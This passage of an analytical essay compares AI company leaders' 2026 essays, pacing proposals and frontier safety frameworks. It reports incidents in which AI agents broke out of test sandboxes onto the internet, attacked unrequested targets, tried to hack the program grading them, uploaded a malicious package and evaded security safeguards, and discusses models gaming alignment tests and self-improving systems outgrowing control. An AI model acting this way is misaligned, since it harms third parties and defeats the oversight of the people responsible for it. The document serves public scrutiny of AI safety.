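Zuckerberg's argument relies partly on users "scrutinizing" the technology. A billion users will find faults that a hundred testers miss, and a company that loses customers over those faults has a reason to fix them. But he weakens this check by promising that Meta will build a private mode in which neither Meta nor any other provider can see what passes between a person and an agent. That would protect people from surveillance, including by Meta, and it is among the best ideas in the essay. It would also make it harder for the company to notice that thousands of agents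 were misbehaving in the same way, or that a user was working on a weapon, even though he wants labs to help law enforcement identify bad actors. Automatic filters could still run inside the private mode, but he doesn't discuss them.

### The hundredfold gain

The last danger Zuckerberg discusses is an AI that improves itself, which is also the most serious objection he raises to his own theory. He writes that a lab will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI direct a "substantial amount" of computing power towards self-improvement. But a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined with a fraction of the world's hardware.

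Zuckerberg's answer is that people must direct the "significant majority of intelligence". He therefore wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to meet the needs of self-improvement and still commit the significant majority to people's goals. PPC Land observed that he defines neither the majority nor a way to verify it across companies. His requirement also concerns intelligence, but he proposes dividing up computing power, and a large gain in efficiency would make the two very different.

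The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose the self-improving system has a share *s* of all computing power and gets *m* times as much intelligence from each unit as everyone else does. Its effective computing power is *sm*, and everyone else's is 1 − *s*. The system's share of the effective total is therefore

*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*)

| Share of hardware held by the system | Effective share with a 10-fold gain | Effective share with a 100-fold gain |
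|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

With Zuckerberg's hundredfold gain, a system running on 1 percent of the hardware would match the other 99 percent. If the system had 20 percent, people would keep 80 percent of the hardware, which most readers would call a significant majority, but only 4 percent of the effective computing power. To leave people with 80 percent of the intelligence, labs could give the system no more than about a quarter of 1 percent of the hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a "substantial amount".

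The argument would recover if the gains spread quickly. If everyone else's hardware also becomes *k* times as efficient, the formula becomes *sm* / (*sm* + *k*(1 − *s*)), and only the ratio of *m* to *k* matters. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations "within months". Suppose that everyone else is always two months behind a system with 20 percent of the hardware:

- If its efficiency doubles once a year, it is about 1.12 times as efficient as the rest and has 22 percent of the effective total. The balance hardly changes.
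- If its efficiency doubles every month, it is four times as efficient and has half the total.
- If its efficiency doubles every week, it is roughly 400 times as efficient and has about 99 percent.

So a balance of power could survive slow self-improvement, but if self-improvement were fast enough, a two-month delay would destroy it. Copying today also depends on people, who publish papers, change employers and train models on other models' answers. A system pursuing its own goals might not explain its discoveries, and a lab that considers a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", as Zuckerberg does, might not share them either.

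Zuckerberg also considers whether several self-improving systems could check one another, but he is rightly doubtful because he sees no clear reason to expect any of them to be benevolent. Even if no single system dominated the others, five systems with 4 percent of the hardware each would leave people with 4 percent of the effective total.

A different defence is that effective computing power isn't the same as power over the world. People own the data centres, power stations and bank accounts, and extra intelligence may bring diminishing advantages. A company could switch off even a brilliant system that had no way to act outside its servers. This argument is reasonable and makes the figures in the table less alarming, but safety would then depend on containment and control. The break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 had just shown how containment can fail.

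The calculation also assumes that the system acts only for itself, because Zuckerberg defines a self-improving AI as one that advances its own goals. If an AI could improve itself while reliably working for people, its share would count as theirs and the problem would mostly disappear. That would require the technical alignment he dismissed earlier in the essay as an idealised technology.

He comes close to admitting it when he says that labs should carefully observe such a system's objectives and their own ability to control them, and "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harm. He does not describe how rivals would coordinate in what he calls probably the most competitive industry in history. He still maintains that letting an AI set its own goals isn't inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power.

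### The critics and the best case for the essay

Chan and Ortutay quote Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. After the recent break-ins, he asked what made Meta think that it or anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wanted governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and to favour tools that people can control. He challenges the weakest part of the essay, although the break-ins are better evidence of careless testing than of what a superintelligence would do.

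Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, was rude about Zuckerberg but agreed with him on open source. He said the public needs shared access to open models for protection when AI can attack voting and benefits systems. He objected to Meta supplying them, because only Meta would gain if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* similarly argued that "access is not power" and that an agent from a giant platform does not give a person control over AI.

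This objection applies most strongly to agents that run on Meta's servers, and less to models that people can download, because Meta can't withdraw or change their copies. Zuckerberg could answer Lane better by promising to publish the weights of the models behind the personal agents, but he promises only "some open source models".

The software writer Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land reports that Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on facilities and equipment in 2026. A theory that safety requires building enormous computing power suits a company with such spending plans, just as Altman's theory of scarcity suited OpenAI in 2024.

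Still, the essay is a large improvement on its predecessor. Zuckerberg now describes how people might lose control of AI, gives the strongest figure against his own theory, and admits that he can't count on a superintelligence being benevolent. Readers can now check his reasoning, which they couldn't do when the earlier essay had only 26 words about "novel safety concerns".

Zuckerberg is also right that alignment alone would not make the future safe, as Amodei and Altman both accept. He adds that the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsibly they explain it. Amodei's June proposal for a veto over releases did not cover models that labs keep for themselves.

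Zuckerberg's theory is easier to defend in a more modest form. Many developers with different models and values are more likely to notice one another's mistakes than a single project is to notice its own, and none of them could easily take over. That is a good reason to spread power while people work on alignment, but Zuckerberg is wrong to treat spreading power as a substitute for that work.

### What Meta promised, and why it opposed delay

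Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on the day Zuckerberg published his essay. The model has 30 billion parameters, runs on a good home computer and has a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Meta's description of the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says Glimmer falls outside the company's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still tested it on biology and chemistry and rated the risk moderate or lower. It inferred the same rating for cyberattack and loss of control, without new tests, because the stronger Muse Spark had received it.

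Glimmer scored 37.0 percent on a virology test, compared with 43.5 for a Google open model of similar size and 48.0 for the much larger Chinese model Kimi K3. Releasing Glimmer was probably safe by the standard of added risk that Zuckerberg set in 2024. But this is little evidence for or against his theory, which concerns superintelligence.

Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune called the company's most advanced model on the market, was a harder test. Meta had rated the first Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons without its safeguards, and anyone with the weights could remove those safeguards. Axios reported that Meta would open "a version" of the new model, so the company may have intended to make it less dangerous first.

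Zuckerberg also proposes that leading labs give the American government technical staff and "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. Officials could then study new abilities and repair critical systems before the public gets the model. This could give them more warning than a test just before release. In return, he wants the government not to hold up releases, because delaying one "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a worse security problem than any specific issue the technology causes.

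Zuckerberg's proposal is close to the opposite of Amodei's plan, under which the government could block a dangerous model. Officials who found something alarming in a checkpoint could warn the company and start patching, but Zuckerberg gives them no power to stop the release. Patching may be enough for a cyber risk, but there may be nothing to patch for a biological one. He allows an exception if American labs are more than a few months ahead, because taking longer to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". He doesn't say who would measure the lead. His claim that falling behind outweighs every specific danger also cannot be right for the loss of control he describes two sections later, since a country gains nothing by being first to build an AI that nobody can control.

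Zuckerberg promises that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and he urges other labs to set up similar oversight. This is a notable commitment from a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes, though those votes let him replace directors who refuse him. The promise covers only releases, so the directors would have nothing to review if Meta kept a self-improving model in-house, which Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous thing a lab could do.

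## Autumn 2026: the essays set beside each firm's rules, releases and policy demands

Zuckerberg had warned in August that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Amodei had called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" in January, but on 12 September 2026 he wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

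Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the July break-in at Hugging Face. He describes the OpenAI models involved as a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

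That window runs from March to September 2027, which makes this one of the few dated forecasts of disaster in any of the essays. It will still be hard to judge, because if no such botnet appears, Amodei may have been wrong about the danger, or companies may have fixed the faults in time.

He also explains why he did not want the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, he says, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, but even without a more capable model, governments could have used a delay to write rules for testing, and engineers could have worked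 on ways to verify a treaty.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law, so Amodei wanted the American government to grant a waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
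3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

The second step answers half of Amodei's January objection to slowing down, because companies that slow down together don't lose ground to one another. The third step does much less to answer the other half, that autocracies would continue anyway, and he still relies on export controls to keep China behind.

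### Altman agrees and Zuckerberg declines

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Over the next few days Altman said that the shift towards safety would require sacrifices worth making (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026) and that pacing did not mean stopping. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that he would not wait for Congress either.

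OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI's models had also escaped onto the internet in July, and deactivating the prototype involved had not prevented another incident.

Zuckerberg answered on 15 September in a post on X, reported most fully in Chinese in 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026). He thought that every lab had the responsibility and the means to take as long over safety as it needed, and gave two reasons why it would. Customers would reject a model that did not do what they asked, so any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind. A lab whose model caused harm would also face heavy legal liability. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on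 safety and security, without asking other companies to go first.

The point about customers shortens his August argument that wide use would prove alignment. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as quoted by Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. That is true of faults that customers notice and suffer from, but market pressure is weak when the people who get hurt are not the ones who choose the product. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke in during a test. The company that Muse Spark 1.1 attacked during a test of that model was in the same position.

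Liability works better here, because a victim can sue without being a customer. It would also have made sense to Amodei, who in November wanted to keep liability at full strength. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic. If a disaster would already bankrupt a firm, the firm has no further financial reason to guard against a larger one.

Zuckerberg's jibe about asking others to go first was only partly fair. Amodei had committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone. But his essay's title referred to the whole frontier, and in September he did not commit Anthropic to any particular reduction in speed. If safety was the reason for Meta's delay, Meta had taken the kind of concrete step that Amodei had so far only recommended.

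They agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Zuckerberg called independent evaluators an industry best practice, said Meta's superintelligence lab already used them in several areas, and hoped for more, and more varied, evaluators. He repeated that most computing power should serve people rather than a race towards self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Huang, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". This slightly overstates the similarity, because Huang denied that AI needed any new rules, while Zuckerberg accepted that a company might have to stop. Later in September he again rejected an industry-wide slowdown but said firms could pause on their own, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

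Amodei and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought a company that paused alone would lose out to its competitors. Altman came close to admitting this. At an event on 15 September, he said that safety and monitoring should come before capability, but conceded that people had reason to fear that competitive pressure would stop companies from putting them first, 澎湃新闻 reported.

### Five principles for a law

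Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November. In June he had asked for outside tests and a government veto over releases. In the new essay he proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| | June | November |
|---|---|---|
| When a company must assess a model | Before release, if training used enough computing power | Whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release |
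| What the authorities can block | Release | Release and internal training |
| Who checks | A government agency or authorised private testers | The same, plus evaluators working inside the company |
| How fast AI may improve AI | No limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
| When capability outruns safety | Block the release of a model with unacceptable risks | Also block training until safety and security catch up |
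| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law would replace them within its own field | States could go further in most areas |

The November version closes the largest gap in the June plan by extending to models that a company keeps in-house. It is also a better answer to Karpf, who asked in September why anyone should let the industry police itself, because a company's own evaluators and promises would no longer be the last check.

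Amodei writes that a government could set the pace of AI development by limiting the computing power that goes into AI research, or by stopping companies from training and deploying stronger models until they have matching safeguards. He is open to both but prefers the second, because a company could then continue by making its models safer. A new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

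The advantage of the second way depends on how well anyone can measure safety. A limit on computing power is crude, but inspectors can check it by counting chips. A company that has to show matching progress in alignment has an incentive to train models to do well on alignment tests, and a model may do well only because it recognises that it is being tested. His evaluators would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, which should make this easier to catch.

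### What Amodei rejects

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as a whole, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think that people can't build it safely. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him, so outsiders have no way to check the promise.

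Amodei also rejects a federal law that would stop states from passing stronger ones. By contrast, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June framework would have written the main state laws into federal law and then barred the states from adding to them. In June Amodei wanted any such ban to be "surgical" and would have left the states subjects like child safety, but by November he wanted them to be free to go further on frontier safety too.

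His third point is that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, though he disagrees with people who think lawsuits alone will make AI safe. Mowshowitz agreed with him on state laws and liability, adding that liability is not enough by itself because the incentives are not aligned. His argument is in effect a reply to Zuckerberg, although Mowshowitz is a critic of Anthropic.

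Mowshowitz was much less satisfied with the theory behind the essay, which he calls "operational excellence". He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic stays at the front, shows that responsible practices are possible, and pressures others to copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

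Amodei concedes that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this trade-off is a bad one, since rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. Amodei weakens his own case in a footnote by writing that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

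### How much a waiting period slows things down

The most original of the five principles is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between the two figures as a sign of pressure on the company from competition and investors.

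If the newest model takes *T* days to build its successor, and the company must wait *W* days before each build starts, the company can produce at most 365 / (*T* + *W*) generations a year.

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

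A 14-day wait hardly matters while people still do much of the work and a new generation takes half a year. It slows development much only if AI takes over and the work shrinks to days. However fast the AI gets, a 14-day wait then allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The rule is therefore well designed for Amodei's stated aim of keeping the process from accelerating out of control.

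The numbers also support his critics. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he withdrew the 50 as too generous and put the new speed at 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would take six more generations to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off. Over six generations, Anthropic's own wait would add 84 days. The legally required wait that Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he said in September that alignment research needed.

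Even the longer wait would delay research less than the table suggests, because older models can continue to do research while the new one is idle. A company might also avoid the wait by improving one model through many small updates, none of which counts as a significant advance. A law would need a measure of how much stronger a model has become, and somebody other than the company to apply it.

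Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on 30 November, and it raises the same difficulty. Lotz reported that they proposed limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and safety standards that companies would share as their systems grew more powerful. This was a large change for Altman, whose June 2025 plan had set no upper limit on AI's intelligence. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new yardstick for capability based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But language models have been better than people at that task for years, so although perplexity can rank models, it doesn't show how far any of them has surpassed people in the abilities people worry about.

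### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January, and he denied that any incident had prompted this. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for catching misuse. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Postponing training delays the creation of a model, while pausing releases keeps finished models from customers, but CyberScoop conflated the two.

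According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to working on alignment and security, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. Researchers from METR, which tests AI systems, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, now had access similar to that of employees.

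These concessions are more substantial than any either rival had announced, apart from OpenAI's September delay. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. However, investors did not seem to think it would cost them much. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

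Anthropic had also been speeding up. In early November, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, and contrasted it with Amodei's call to slow down. Amodei could reply that this acceleration was the first reason he gave for that call in September, but a six-week delay offsets only a small part of a doubling in speed.

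The finding does count in favour of outside evaluators. Anthropic had given METR access, and METR still published an awkward result about the company weeks before its share sale. An evaluator that had seen only finished models could hardly have measured how quickly Anthropic was making them.

### Three sets of safety rules

Each firm has a frontier safety framework, which is its written rules on which abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. The versions compared here are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the framework Meta applied to Muse Spark in April 2026.

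| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by a model | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |
| What triggers action | Reaching a threshold calls for stronger safeguards and a public account of the risk | "High" ability requires safeguards before release, "Critical" ability requires them during development | A "high" rating requires safeguards that reduce the risk before release |
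| Who decides | The chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Meta's managers; Zuckerberg has promised that independent directors will review releases |

All three firms track the risk of biological weapons under their rules, but neither "The Gentle Singularity" nor "Personal Superintelligence" mentions these weapons. The rules show better than the essays what the companies' safety staff worry about, and the staff of the three firms largely agree on this danger.

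Concentrated power was the main danger in Altman's principles of April 2026 and in Zuckerberg's essay that August, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has a threshold for it. The two leaders write the most about this danger, yet they have bound their companies to very little that would prevent it. An innocent explanation for the missing thresholds is that the companies' frameworks rely on testing what a model can do, and no such test can show whether too few people control it. A company could still write rules about this, such as a limit on how long it may keep a model to itself, or a requirement that a second party approve very large uses of computing power, as Amodei suggested in January.

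OpenAI's rules also omit the accidental takeover that Altman described to bankers in July 2025, in which a president follows an AI's good advice without understanding it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework tracks and chosen to handle it through its usage policies. Those policies can forbid a political campaign from using ChatGPT to manipulate voters, but they don't obviously apply to Altman's scenario.

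The essays and the rules have come closest together on self-improvement. Altman treated it as good news in 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI's framework already counted it as a danger. Meta has no separate category for it, while Zuckerberg presents it in his essay as the hardest problem for his theory. According to Constantin, Anthropic announced in the autumn that its models had reached its own threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research. The 14-day wait came a few weeks later. Amodei chose it as an experiment, and the rules did not require it.

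Meta decides whether a model is safe to release after taking into account the safeguards around it. This weakness in its rules matters more for Meta than it would for its rivals, because those safeguards would offer little protection if Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it said in August it would. The directors who review such a release would need to ask for the model's rating without safeguards.

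The Future of Life Institute, whose head had criticised Zuckerberg's August essay, grades the companies in its AI Safety Index. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, using about three dozen indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. Independent experts then grade the companies on this evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

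The firms whose leaders write more about danger rank higher, partly because the index gives companies credit for publishing information. A firm that discusses its risks at length scores better than one that runs the same risks but says less about them. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence. The grades came too early to reflect Meta's long safety report on Muse Spark, which would probably have raised its grade, or the change Anthropic made to its rules two months later.

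### Anthropic and the promise to pause

That change concerned Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its original 2023 policy, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral part of that commitment, which was consistent with the argument against stopping that Amodei had made a few weeks earlier.

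By November Anthropic was delaying training and releases without having promised to, so its conduct was arguably better than its rules. But a company can abandon a voluntary delay as easily as it began one, and Amodei describes his measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The old promise would have been most useful when Anthropic badly wanted to continue. Amodei's proposed law would restore something like that promise for every company at once. If Congress passes the law, this is a more coherent position than either the old promise or no promise.

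Between July and September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In its own assessment in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything.

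In his September essay, Amodei calls these incidents less severe than OpenAI's. He asks every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. His main evidence is OpenAI's failure, which is convenient for a competitor, but Anthropic did publish an unflattering diagnosis of its own models.

The strongest attack on Anthropic came from people who share its fears about AI. The Next Web reported that on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's dropped commitment to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark and some people who want AI to go faster. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic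 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the safety community had once been the company's closest ally.

Amodei defended the strategy in his essay twelve days later. He wrote that the Race to the Top does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than ...". He pointed to occasions when Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and admitted to many mistakes. He answered the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of danger, because the signers could accept that he is sincere and still object that his company is helping to bring about what he warns of.

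Some of Amodei's staff may not share the views in his essays either. In late November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Lotz calls the idea hotly contested, and says Amodei rejected it and disputed the reporting. Employees who expected a safe handover would disagree with Amodei that a lasting loss of human control is a catastrophe in itself.

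### OpenAI and its three researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

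Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers sent, and both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety. But the timing hurts OpenAI in one respect, because four weeks earlier Altman had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Amodei's example of such an evaluator is METR. If that access had already been in place, researchers would have had less to pass on privately. The dispute is a reason to judge the promise by what evaluators may see and publish rather than by whether they work in OpenAI's offices.

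OpenAI's conduct fits Altman's words better on the pace of development. He said in July that the industry might have to slow down, and OpenAI delayed training its strongest models in September. However, both of OpenAI's known pauses followed a breach, and a firm that pauses only after something goes wrong is relying on the first failure being small. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

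### Meta and the two agreements

Zuckerberg's statement that Meta held back Muse for months makes the company's record look more cautious than his essays do. Meta's safety report on the first Muse Spark partly supports him, since it describes safeguards that take time to build. Meta also uses outside testers, a remedy that all three leaders now endorse. Such testers can catch a company's mistakes, but they can also make their own. Irregular, the firm that left Muse Spark 1.1 connected to the internet, was an outside evaluator.

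All three firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. Amodei welcomed it because it encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and three other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Zuckerberg had already accepted most of this. He had praised independent evaluators two weeks before the signing, and auditors who cannot delay a release are consistent with his August essay.

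Anthropic and OpenAI were among the ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with six countries, but Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Meta's absence is consistent with Zuckerberg's refusal to join a coordinated slowdown, although signing it would not have slowed Meta down. Google did not sign either, even though Hassabis had backed Amodei's call in September.
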